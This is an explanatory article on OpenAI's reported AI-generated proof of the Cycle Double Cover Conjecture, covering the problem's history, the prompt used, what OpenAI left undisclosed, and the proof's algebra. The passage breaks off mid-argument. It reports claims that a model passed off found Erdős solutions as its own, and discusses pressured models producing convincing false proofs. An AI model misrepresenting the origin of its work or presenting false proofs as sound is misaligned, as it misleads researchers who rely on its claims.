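# How mathematicians and the press received OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture

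## The conjecture, and AI's record in mathematics before July 2026

The Cycle Double Cover Conjecture belongs to graph theory, the branch of mathematics that studies networks of points and lines. On 10 July 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a three-page proof of it, which its language model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had produced. The proof is correct. Graph theorists had worked on the conjecture for at least half a century, and several people had announced proofs that turned out to be wrong when checked. OpenAI had previously had to retract one claim about mathematics, though another had held up very well.

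### Graphs, cycles and bridges

A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining pairs of them. Two vertices may have several edges between them. A cycle is a closed loop of edges that visits no vertex twice. A cycle double cover is a list of cycles in which every edge appears exactly twice.

The eight corners and twelve edges of a cube form a graph, and the border of each face is a cycle of four edges. Every edge lies where two faces meet, so the six borders together use every edge twice and form a cycle double cover. A double cover may include the same cycle more than once. Carmesin, in *The cycle double cover theorem*, gives the example of the bowtie, two triangles that share a single vertex. Its only double cover consists of each triangle taken twice.

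A graph with a bridge has no cycle double cover. A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects part of the graph, like a single edge between two otherwise separate triangles. A cycle that crossed the bridge could return to its start only by crossing the bridge again, which a cycle may not do. So a bridge lies on no cycle, and no list of cycles can cover it. The conjecture is that every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover.

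The question also interests people who study surfaces. The cube is an example of a cubic graph, in which exactly three edges meet at every vertex. Given a double cover of any connected cubic graph, one can sew a disc into each cycle, and the discs join to form a surface with the graph drawn on it without crossings. Chan (2009), in *A survey of the cycle double cover conjecture*, explains that for cubic graphs a double cover and a drawing of this kind are equivalent. For graphs in general, the claim about drawings is called the strong embedding conjecture, and it is harder than the cycle double cover conjecture. The graph theorist Sang-il Oum notes in his exposition of the new proof, *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture by OpenAI* (2026), that it is still open.

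### Who posed it, and when

The conjecture's origin is unclear. George Szekeres stated it for cubic graphs in 1973, Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh published an equivalent version in 1978, and Paul Seymour stated it for all bridgeless graphs in 1979. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* names all four, but lists W. T. Tutte first. The case for crediting Tutte rests on a letter he wrote in July 1987 to the Austrian graph theorist Herbert Fleischner, who had asked him where the conjecture came from. Tutte did not know either, but he thought it had been "well established in mathematical conversation long before anyone thought of publishing it".

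Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, reproduces the letter to correct the press, most of which had called the problem 50 years old. Zhang puts its age at 80 years or more, but this is an inference, because Tutte gave no date for the conversations. The letter does date one of Tutte's papers to 1948, and that paper proved the conjecture for an important class of cubic graphs.

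The class consists of the cubic graphs that are 3-edge-colourable: one can paint every edge red, blue or green so that the three edges at each vertex all differ. The red and blue edges together then meet every vertex exactly twice, so they fall apart into separate cycles. The same goes for red with green and for blue with green. Each edge belongs to two of the three pairings, and the cycles from all three make a double cover. (OpenAI's paper credits this observation to Szekeres, whose article came 25 years after Tutte's.)

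The argument for the cube also works for planar graphs, which can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossings, with the regions of the drawing in place of the faces. In 1994 Brian Alspach, Luis Goddyn and Cun-Quan Zhang proved the conjecture for the much larger class of bridgeless graphs that contain no subdivision of the Petersen graph. The Petersen graph has ten vertices and can be drawn as a pentagon around a five-pointed star, with five edges connecting the two. A subdivision of it is the same graph with extra vertices placed along its edges. The Petersen graph is a standard counterexample in this part of graph theory, and is the smallest bridgeless cubic graph that is not 3-edge-colourable.

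Mathematicians had already proved easier versions of the conjecture, in which cycles cover each edge four or six times instead of twice. An even subgraph is a set of edges that meets every vertex an even number of times, and it always splits into cycles. Every bridgeless graph has three even subgraphs that together contain all its edges. This follows from a theorem about edge labellings called nowhere-zero flows, which OpenAI's proof also uses. In 1983 Jean-Claude Bermond, Bill Jackson and François Jaeger took those three subgraphs and their four combinations, where a combination keeps the edges that lie in an odd number of the subgraphs combined. Each edge of the graph lies in exactly four of the resulting seven even subgraphs. Genghua Fan later found a way to cover every edge six times. Combining these covers gives every even number from four upwards, and an odd number works only when the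 whole graph is itself an even subgraph. For bridgeless graphs in general, two was therefore the only case left.

### Snarks, and the proofs that failed

Most attacks on the problem began by asking what a counterexample with as few edges as possible would look like. No vertex in such a graph has just one edge, because that edge would be a bridge. If a vertex has two edges, merging them into one gives a smaller graph, which must have a double cover, and that cover carries over to the original. If a vertex has four or more, a lemma of Fleischner's lets one detach two well-chosen edges and join their far ends with a single new edge, without creating a bridge. The smaller graph again has a double cover, and any cycle that uses the new edge can be rerouted through the old vertex, then split in two if it now passes that vertex twice. In both cases the original graph has a double cover and so isn't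 a counterexample, which means that every vertex of a smallest counterexample has exactly three edges.

The graph must also not be 3-edge-colourable, or Tutte's argument would cover it. This leaves the snarks. Chan defines a snark as a cubic graph that has no loops or parallel edges, is not 3-edge-colourable, and cannot be separated into two pieces, each containing a cycle, by removing fewer than four edges. Goddyn showed that every cycle in a smallest counterexample must have at least ten edges, and Andreas Huck raised this minimum to twelve with a computer search. But raising the minimum could never prove the conjecture by itself, because Martin Kochol had constructed snarks whose shortest cycles are arbitrarily long.

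DeVos (2007), in *Cycle double cover conjecture*, an entry on the Open Problem Garden website, called the conjecture "among the most important open problems in graph theory". Souza (2012), in *A Constructive Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, claimed to prove that double covers exist and that an algorithm could build them quickly. Souza tried to do this by proving a stronger statement, that any set of cycles with no edge in common extends to a double cover. According to David Eppstein's blog post *cycle double covers* (2012), Souza found a hole in one lemma while trying to answer a question from Seymour, and three graph theorists, Andrew King, Tony Huynh and Sang-il Oum, found that the stronger statement is false.

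Their counterexample is the Petersen graph, with its two five-edge cycles as the starting set. The rest of the cover would have to use each of the five spokes twice and each of the ten other edges once, for 20 uses in all. Every remaining cycle would have to alternate between spokes and other edges, and would need an even number of spokes to return to the side it started from. It would therefore have two or four spokes, and a length of four or eight. The Petersen graph has no cycle of length four, so every remaining cycle would have length eight, which is impossible because 20 is not a multiple of eight.

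In *Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (2014), Clarke tried induction, adding one edge at a time and repairing the cover after each addition. Clarke withdrew the paper within three months over a critical error in one theorem, and thanked Seymour for pointing it out. *A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (2015), which treats cubic graphs, and *A Simple Proof for the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (2018) made the stronger claim that every cycle in the graph belongs to some double cover. Neither persuaded graph theorists that the problem was solved. OpenAI's 2026 paper has the same title as the 2015 one, and a specialist who knew nothing else about it would have had good reason to expect it to be unconvincing too.

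### OpenAI and the Erdős problems

OpenAI's reputation among mathematicians came largely from its dealings with the website erdosproblems.com. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of questions, some with cash prizes. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on the site and marking each as open or solved.

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that the company's model GPT-5 had dealt with ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on his site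 meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found such papers, and Weil deleted his post.

Olson's Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025), was harsher than Bloom's account, describing the model as having scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. Finding forgotten papers that the keeper of the list had missed is useful work, and Sellke's wording had been accurate. The damage came from an executive who took "listed as open" to mean "unsolved" and told the public so.

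Others made the same mistake. At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price announced that a model had solved Problem 333 by itself. Within hours another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. On 4 January 2026 they had a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the results that followed. A team led by Google DeepMind ran about 700 problems marked open through its Gemini model, solved four, and found old solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported that an agent had settled 9 of 353 problems, at a few hundred dollars each. Most of these problems were minor. Bloom complained about papers of 100 to 200 pages, written and checked by AI, that no human had read or would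 ever read.

The unit distance problem was important. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs, among *n* points in the plane, can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős did somewhat better with a much finer grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some whole numbers *m* are sums of two squares in many ways. Erdős chose such an *m* and shrank the grid so that points originally √*m* apart were one unit apart, which gave a typical point many neighbours at distance one. This yields about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for a constant *c*, and the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and most experts agreed.

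OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May, in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, that they were wrong. An internal model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ = 0.014 works. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with the integers of larger number systems. It kept a set of primes fixed while the number systems grew without limit, which produces lattices in ever higher dimensions, and then projected a piece of each lattice onto the plane.

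This time OpenAI had asked outside mathematicians to check the argument before announcing it. Nine of them, including Bloom, wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which contains a shorter version of the proof and their individual comments on it. In it Sawin explains why people had missed the idea. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one number system and take more and more points. The count then comes out the same whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample himself without success. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier, called the result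 "both surprising and impressive".

They also had reservations. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that if someone had assembled the same experts to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. She objected that the model's paper did not cite closely related work, and warned that one success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, outside experts got only an edited version of the model's reasoning. They could still check the proof itself, and Victor Wang, another of the nine, said people might have been less willing to spend the time if it had been longer.

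Gowers and Bloom both distinguished between disproving a conjecture and proving one. Bloom thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been "truly incredible". Gowers at first misheard the news, believed that the model had proved Erdős right, and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved the next morning to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he could imagine a machine finding by trying many things and getting lucky. He did not expect the relief to last, and bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could explain away as easier than they had looked. Seven weeks later OpenAI published its model's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture.

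## What OpenAI announced on 10 July 2026

OpenAI released the proof through a post on X by Ethan Knight, one of its researchers. Knight wrote that the company had made GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra generally available the day before, and that the model had produced a proof of the conjecture "using 64 subagents in just under one hour". Subagents are copies of a model that work in parallel on parts of a task while another copy coordinates them. Knight also shared two PDFs, one containing the proof and the other the prompt. King of Computer Media's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Solves 50-Year Graph Theory Problem* (2026) reproduces the post.

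*A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* lists OpenAI as its author and names no person. A "Statement of AI use" at the end of the introduction describes the proof as "entirely due to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra" and credits the write-up to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol. So the text that mathematicians read isn't what the 64 subagents wrote. The phrase "the writeup with Codex" leaves open how much a person edited the text.

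OpenAI timed the proof to the model's public release, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The announcement therefore also advertised the model, and readers had reason to wonder what OpenAI had left out, but they could check the three-page proof themselves.

### Ultra mode, and who could use it

Ultra is a setting that runs several copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, at the same time. OpenAI first described it on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), when only a small group of trusted partners had access. OpenAI's launch page of 9 July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives the default as four copies. Running several copies uses more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and that OpenAI charges for) but produces better results in less time.

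The gains from ultra look modest on the launch page. It raised the model's score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing. Some of the charts go up to 16 agents, while the run that produced the proof used 64.

In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends this way of working for complex tasks that "divide cleanly into independent workstreams". Each step of a short proof depends on earlier ones, but the search for a proof can be divided this way, because 64 agents can try 64 ideas and only one has to work.

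Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, pointed out that the public could use this model, whereas the one behind the unit distance result was internal. Ultra came with the Pro and Enterprise plans in ChatGPT Work, and Codex also offered it on the cheaper Plus plan. Subscribers who switched it on got four agents by default, so the default set-up was not quite the same as OpenAI's.

It was enough for serious research, though. Within weeks, two teams used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to prove the same result about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states to stop anyone from splitting an encrypted message into two readable copies. They submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. Seyoon Ragavan, an MIT graduate student who had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier, wrote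 one of the papers. Ragavan let the system work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it where necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, who wrote the other, used a system built at UCLA to help models propose and criticise solutions. Ananth wasn't surprised by the coincidence, because "everybody has access to it".

### The prompt

OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* is two pages long, and only about a fifth of it states the problem. On the forum Hacker News, mNovak found it interesting how much of the prompt consists of telling the large language model (LLM) to actually solve the problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, similarly told Scientific American that most of it is "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". Many mathematicians have found that these models avoid hard problems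 by citing the people who failed to solve them.

OpenAI told the model to assume that a complete proof exists and not to answer that the problem is open. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* notes that this ruled out the model's most likely honest answer. When another Hacker News user asked the older ChatGPT 5.5 how likely its successor was to settle the conjecture in three pages, ChatGPT 5.5 put the chance close to zero. An agent that starts from that estimate has little reason to keep trying.

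The assumption also committed the model to looking for a proof rather than a counterexample. That saved effort because the conjecture is true. If it had been false, the same line would have pushed 64 agents towards a convincing but wrong proof.

OpenAI also told the model that partial progress would not count, and listed what it would reject:

- proofs for special classes of graphs
- covers that use some edges other than twice
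- versions with cycles of bounded length or with cycles chosen in advance
- reductions to another unproved conjecture
- computer checks up to a fixed size
- possible counterexamples without a proof that no double cover exists

Much of this list matches what mathematicians had achieved, such as the proof for planar graphs and the fourfold and sixfold covers. A model could easily have returned a similar result and labelled it progress.

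Readers most noticed the instruction to spend at least eight hours on the problem "before even thinking of returning or giving up". The model returned a proof in less than one hour, so it did not follow the instruction literally. The instruction makes more sense as a way to keep the model from giving up early than as a minimum running time. If all 64 agents were busy for most of that hour, they did far more than eight hours of work in total.

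OpenAI also asked the coordinating agent to begin with a wide range of approaches and not to assign a fixed number of agents to each. It gave eleven examples, including flows, algebraic viewpoints, embeddings in surfaces and induction. Two of these were relevant to the eventual proof, which combines a flow with linear algebra. But a graph theorist would have put both on any such list, and the prompt contains no lemma or construction from the proof.

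OpenAI added, "Do not tell most agents the currently favored approach", because it worried that they would all converge on the same "attractive but incomplete reduction". The conjecture has many such reductions. The reduction to snarks, for instance, is elegant and correct, but for decades nobody could solve the problem that remained.

Hiding the favourite approach doesn't help if the agents arrive at it independently, which is a real risk with copies of one model. OpenAI therefore had the coordinating agent keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea rather than wording, and move agents away from crowded ones. The coordinating agent was also told to keep several incompatible approaches going for multiple rounds, and to let agents share ideas only once they had developed them far enough to expose their gaps. This keeps an approach that looks poor at first from being dropped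 or absorbed into a more popular one too early.

The prompt also has a rule for dead ends. If an approach comes down to a lemma as hard as the conjecture itself, the coordinating agent should mark it as blocked and reopen it only when someone proposes a really new mechanism. In *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!*, Spencer sums up the attitude as "Quit the avenue, not the problem."

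A model that is not allowed to stop without a proof is more likely to produce a false one that looks correct. To catch false proofs, OpenAI had adversarial agents test every candidate against a list of specific errors. One error was using closed walks that repeat an edge in place of cycles, which makes the conjecture trivial. If you replace every edge of a connected graph with two parallel copies, each vertex has an even number of edges, so a single closed walk can use every copy exactly once. In the original graph, that walk uses every edge exactly twice, even if the graph has a bridge and therefore no cycle double cover.

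The adversarial agents were also to look for reductions that create a bridge. A common strategy is to remove part of the graph, cover what remains, and then put the missing part back, but if the removal leaves a bridge, the smaller graph has no double cover. The agents were also to look for circular arguments, because several known statements are equivalent to the conjecture and a proof that assumes one of them is circular. The remaining checks were for edges not covered exactly twice, and for mistakes with parallel edges, disconnected graphs and vertices whose removal disconnects the graph.

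OpenAI told the coordinating agent to demand lemmas, constructions, equations or counterexamples from the other agents, and to reject "vague optimism" and any claim that an unproved step is "routine". This matters because a proof can fail at a single step, as Souza's and Clarke's attempts each did.

The last paragraph of the prompt allowed the model to search the web for ordinary mathematical background and standard named theorems, but not for a solution to the conjecture or merely to find out whether the problem was open. An unrestricted search would have turned up several false proofs and many pages listing the problem as unsolved. The restriction also guarded against a repeat of Weil's mistake over the Erdős problems. The model could still read the older literature on flows and covers, and OpenAI published no record of what the model looked up.

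Sutherland is right about the instructions on stopping, but those on managing and checking the agents take up more of the prompt. They tell the model how to direct its effort, and it could work very hard without following any of them. On Hacker News, kypro suggested that GPT-5.6 doesn't behave this way unprompted because the same instructions would be bad advice for most problems. A very broad search gives poor results for a long time, and someone with an ordinary question wants a decent answer soon. mNovak expected future models to work out such strategies for themselves, and compared the prompt to the old trick of telling GPT-4 to think step by step.

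OpenAI did not publish a run with a plainer prompt, so readers can't tell from the July release which instructions mattered. The prompt supports the claim that the mathematics came from the model, but people chose the problem, told the model to assume that the answer was yes, and designed the search.

### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI did not say how many times it had tried the conjecture before this run, or how many versions of the prompt it had used. It also did not list other problems the model had failed to solve, disclose the cost, or publish any of the agents' reasoning.

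The number of attempts doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but the missing numbers matter for judging the model, because a system that solves a famous problem on its first try is very different from one that solves one problem in a thousand. According to The Decoder, Bloom noted that big AI companies were working on many open problems at once and "only reporting the successes, of course". Wood had given a similar warning in May.

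The prompt looks like a standard text that OpenAI adapted to one problem after another. OpenAI tells the model not to search for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", although the conjecture is not a benchmark, and the text begins under the heading "Current task statement". One instruction allows the model to report its strongest partial derivation if no proof survives, but a later one forbids it to return any partial result. Some readers on Hacker News suspected that OpenAI had added lines in response to failed runs, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the prompt alone.

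Only outsiders estimated the cost. A Hacker News user, riknos314, assumed that all 64 agents wrote continuously for an hour at 40 to 70 tokens per second, based on the speed of the earlier GPT-5.5. That would produce 9 to 16 million tokens, which would cost about $275 to $485 at OpenAI's price of $30 per million. The user added that tool use and input might cost another 10 to 15%, and estimated about $13,000 for a much faster version of the service, which another user thought OpenAI was unlikely to have used. Four days later King of Computer Media called these numbers "industry estimates". They are one person's reasonable guess at the retail price of the successful run, excluding any failed runs.

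OpenAI had been more open about some of this before. In February 2026 it ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions written by experts, and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Because the set was fixed, readers could count the failures. With the unit distance result in May, OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's reasoning and the companion paper by outside mathematicians. The July announcement included neither, though OpenAI later added a version of the proof that a computer can check.

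OpenAI's next big release, on 1 August, was *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). This time OpenAI included walkthroughs of the reasoning, which a model had reconstructed from unpublished records, and gave a cost of less than $2,000 per problem, but it left out the prompts. It again didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without success. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the disclosure "a decent level of transparency", but wanted to see the prompts.

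## How the proof works

Readers can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. Most of the results it uses are old. Graph theorists have known since the 1970s how to label the edges of any bridgeless graph in a certain way, and the proof turns those labels into a cycle double cover. The new part is just over a page of algebra with zeros and ones.

### Reducing the problem to cubic graphs

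*A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* deals only with cubic graphs and cites a 1985 survey by Jaeger to show that this is enough. Fleischner's lemma gives one way to reduce the general case to cubic graphs. Kintali (2026) uses a more direct construction in *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I*, a longer proof along the same lines as OpenAI's.

The construction replaces each vertex with a ring of new vertices, one for each edge that met the old vertex, and attaches each of those edges to its own vertex on the ring. (A vertex with two edges becomes two vertices joined by a pair of parallel edges.) Every new vertex has two ring edges and one old edge, so the new graph is cubic. It also has no bridge, because every edge lies on a cycle. Each ring edge lies on its ring, and each old edge lay on a cycle of the original graph, which one can complete in the new graph by following part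 of each ring it meets.

If the new graph has a cycle double cover, shrinking every ring back to a single vertex produces one for the original graph. Cycles that stayed on one ring disappear. Each of the others becomes a closed route that repeats no edge, and if it passes a vertex more than once, it can be split into cycles. Every original edge still appears exactly twice. An edge from a vertex to itself is already a cycle, so it can be set aside at the start and included twice in the final cover.

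### Nowhere-zero flows

A three-bit label is a string of three binary digits, such as 100 or 011. Labels add digit by digit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0 and 100 + 110 = 010. Any label added to itself gives 000, so adding a label is the same as subtracting it. A nowhere-zero flow gives every edge one of the seven labels other than 000, so that the labels at each vertex add up to 000. The three labels at a vertex of a cubic graph must all differ, because if two were equal they would cancel, and the third would have to be 000, which isn't allowed.

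A graph with a bridge has no such flow. The labels at each vertex sum to 000, so the sum over all the vertices on one side of the bridge is also 000. An edge with both ends on that side is counted twice and cancels, leaving only the bridge's label. That label would therefore have to be 000, which is not allowed. The rest of the proof does not refer to bridges.

Tutte first defined flows with whole numbers. Each edge gets a direction and a number, like a pipe carrying that much water, and the total flowing into each vertex must equal the total flowing out. In a *k*-flow the numbers run from 1 to *k* − 1. Tutte proved that a graph has an 8-flow exactly when it has a nowhere-zero flow with the eight three-bit labels, and conjectured that some single value of *k* works for every bridgeless graph. Kilpatrick proved this with *k* = 8 in *Tutte's First Colour-Cycle Conjecture* (1975), a master's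 thesis at the University of Cape Town. Jaeger proved the same theorem independently. Seymour later lowered eight to six, but OpenAI's proof doesn't need this improvement. Tutte also conjectured that five is enough, and *Integer Flows on Cyclic Covers of Graphs* (2026) describes finding the best possible value as a fundamental problem in the subject.

OpenAI's proof relies heavily on the 8-flow theorem, which it cites without proving. Oum gives a short proof of the theorem for graphs that stay connected when any two edges are removed. It uses spanning trees, which are sets of edges that connect all the vertices without containing a cycle. Oum first adds a parallel copy of every edge, so disconnecting the graph takes at least six removals. A theorem of Tutte and Crispin Nash-Williams then guarantees three spanning trees with no edge in common. Merging the copies again may make the trees overlap,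 but no edge can be in all three, because each edge had only two copies.

Each edge outside a given tree forms exactly one cycle with edges of the tree. The edges that lie in an odd number of these cycles form an even subgraph, which contains every edge outside the tree. The three trees therefore give three even subgraphs. The first digit of an edge's label is 1 if the edge belongs to the first subgraph, and the other two digits work the same way. Every edge lies outside at least one tree, so no label is 000. Each subgraph has an even number of edges at every vertex, so the labels at each vertex add up to 000.

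Kilpatrick built whole-number flows from three such subgraphs by sending 1 unit around the cycles of the first, 2 around those of the second and 4 around those of the third. No edge carries more than 7 units, and none carries 0, because 1, 2 and 4 never cancel, whatever their directions. If removing two edges would disconnect the graph, Kilpatrick shrank one of them to a point, found a flow on the smaller graph, and restored the edge with the same amount of flow as the other.

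The three subgraphs together contain every edge, but they don't form a double cover, because an edge labelled 100 is in only one of them and an edge labelled 111 is in all three. Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger's fourfold cover of 1983 also started from three such subgraphs. The remaining difficulty, as Carmesin describes it, is that the flow is "not quite a cycle double cover" and one has to modify it at each vertex until it becomes one.

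### From one label to two

OpenAI's proof replaces the single label on each edge with a pair of different three-bit labels. At every vertex, each of the eight possible labels must appear on either none of the three edges or exactly two.

Pairs like these immediately give a double cover. The edges whose pair contains a given label, say 011, form separate cycles, because each vertex meets either none or two of these edges. The same is true of the other seven labels. Each edge has two labels in its pair, so the cycles from all eight labels together cover it exactly twice.

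3-edge-colourings are a special case. Every red edge gets the pair {000, 100}, every blue edge {000, 010} and every green edge {100, 010}. A vertex has one edge of each colour, so each of the three labels appears there twice. The resulting cycles are the ones Tutte used. A snark has no such colouring, but with eight labels instead of three, the pairs can vary from one vertex to the next.

Suitable pairs are easy to find at a single vertex. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (Hušek and Šámal, 2026) describes the construction in terms of faces, which makes it easier to picture. When a vertex is drawn on paper, its three edges *a*, *b* and *c* divide the paper around it into three sectors. The sector between *c* and *a* can have any label *t*. We then go around the vertex, adding the flow label of each edge we cross. If f(a) is the flow label of *a*, the second sector gets t + f(a) and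 the third gets t + f(a) + f(b). Crossing *c* adds f(c) and returns us to the first sector, where the label is still *t* because the three flow labels add up to 000.

Each edge's pair consists of the labels of the two sectors beside it. The three sectors have different labels and each borders two edges, so the condition holds at this vertex for any *t*.

In a planar graph, the same idea works for the whole drawing at once. The outer region is labelled 000, and every other region's label is the sum of the flow labels on the edges crossed to reach it. This sum is the same for every route, so each edge has a single pair of labels, one from the region on each side. A graph that cannot be drawn without crossings has no such regions, only the sectors around each vertex, and the two ends of an edge may give it different pairs.

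### Making the two ends agree

The smallest example has two vertices, *u* and *v*, joined by three parallel edges *a*, *b* and *c*. The edges have flow labels 100, 010 and 110, which add up to 000. Their order is *a*, *b*, *c* around *u* and *b*, *a*, *c* around *v*, and the labelling at each vertex starts in the sector between the last edge and the first. If both starting sectors are labelled 000, the two sector labels beside *c* are the same at both ends, but those beside *a* and *b* are not. If the starting label at *v* is 110 instead, the labels match for all three edges.

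| Edge | Flow label | Pair at *u*, starting from 000 | Pair at *v*, starting from 000 | Pair at *v*, starting from 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 100 | {000, 100} | {010, 110} | {000, 100} |
| *b* | 010 | {100, 110} | {000, 010} | {100, 110} |
| *c* | 110 | {000, 110} | {000, 110} | {000, 110} |

The label 000 now appears on *a* and *c*, 100 on *a* and *b*, and 110 on *b* and *c*. The double cover therefore consists of three cycles with two edges each: *ac*, *ab* and *bc*. The other five labels don't appear.

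Because this graph is planar, a flat drawing shows where the 110 comes from. The starting sector at *v* belongs to the region between *b* and *c*, and going around *u* gives that region the label 110.

For a larger graph, one has to choose a starting label t_v at every vertex *v* so that all the edges agree at once. OpenAI's proof writes this as a system of equations. Going around a vertex in the order *a*, *b*, *c* produces these pairs:

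- for *a*: t and t + f(a)
- for *b*: t + f(a) and t + f(a) + f(b)
- for *c*: t and t + f(c)

Each edge's first label is *t* plus an offset, which is f(a) for the middle edge and 000 for the other two. Its second label is the first plus the edge's own flow label.

Take an edge *e* between *u* and *v*. Its pair at *u* has the form {A, A + f(e)}, and its pair at *v* has the form {B, B + f(e)}. These are the same pair when A equals B, and also when A and B differ by f(e), because then the same two labels appear in the opposite order. So A + B must be either 000 or f(e). Let ε_e be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and let d_e be the sum of the edge's offsets at its two ends. The condition becomes

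t_u + t_v + ε_e f(e) = d_e

with one such equation for every edge. The flow and the offsets are fixed in advance, and the unknowns are the starting labels t_v and the digits ε_e.

In the example, *a* is the middle edge at *v*, with offset 010, and *b* is the middle edge at *u*, with offset 100, so d_a = 010, d_b = 100 and d_c = 000. The equations require t_u + t_v to be 010 or 110 for *a*, 100 or 110 for *b*, and 000 or 110 for *c*. Only 110 satisfies all three, and it makes ε equal to 1 on every edge. Taking t_u = 000 gives t_v = 110, as in the table. The other seven choices of t_u also work, with t_v = t_u + 110, but they only rename the labels without changing the cycles.

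Hušek and Šámal regard the right-hand side d_e as the key novelty in OpenAI's approach. A 3-edge-colourable graph does not need it. Using the colours as flow labels and going around every vertex in the order red, blue, green gives each edge the same offset at both ends. Every d_e is then 000, and starting from 000 everywhere solves the system. A snark has no such colouring, so some d_e may be nonzero, and the proof has to show that a solution exists.

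### Why the equations always have a solution

A cubic graph with *n* vertices has 3*n*/2 edges, and each edge gives three equations, one per digit, for a total of 9*n*/2. There are also 9*n*/2 unknown digits, three for each vertex and one for each edge. These equal counts don't guarantee a solution, because adding the same label to every t_v leaves the left-hand sides unchanged. The equations therefore aren't all independent, and some might contradict others.

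If a set of equations between binary digits has no solution, some of them add up to 0 = 1. OpenAI's paper expresses this in terms of dual vector spaces, while Kintali and Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, work with 0 = 1 directly. The proof therefore has to show that whenever adding some of the digit equations cancels all the unknowns, the right-hand sides add up to 0.

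For each edge *e*, let η_e stand for the digits selected from its equation. One can treat η_e as a rule that turns any label into a single digit by adding up the label's selected digits. For example, the rule that selects the first and third digits turns 110 into 1 + 0 = 1. These rules are the dual vectors in OpenAI's paper. There are eight of them, including the zero rule, which selects no digits and turns every label into 0.

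The unknowns cancel only if two conditions hold. First, the rule η_e must turn f(e) into 0, because ε_e appears only in the equation of *e*, where it multiplies f(e). Second, the rules of the three edges at *v* must add up to the zero rule, because t_v appears in the equations of all three. This means that each digit is selected on an even number of those edges.

The next step is to add up the right-hand sides. Each d_e is the sum of two offsets, one from each end of the edge, so one can take the sum vertex by vertex instead of edge by edge. At a vertex with edges in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, only *b* has an offset that may contribute, and that offset is f(a). The vertex therefore contributes a single digit, λ = η_b(f(a)).

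The central observation of the proof is that λ depends only on how many of the three rules at the vertex are nonzero: it is 1 if that number is odd and 0 if it is even. To see why, start from η_c(f(c)) = 0. Since η_c is the sum of η_a and η_b, and f(c) is the sum of f(a) and f(b), this expands into

η_a(f(a)) + η_a(f(b)) + η_b(f(a)) + η_b(f(b)) = 0.

The first and last terms are 0 by the cancellation conditions. The middle two must therefore be equal, so η_a(f(b)) is also λ.

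If λ is 1, then η_a and η_b are both nonzero, because each turns some label into 1. η_c is also nonzero, because it turns f(a) into 0 + 1 = 1. So the number of nonzero rules is three, which is odd.

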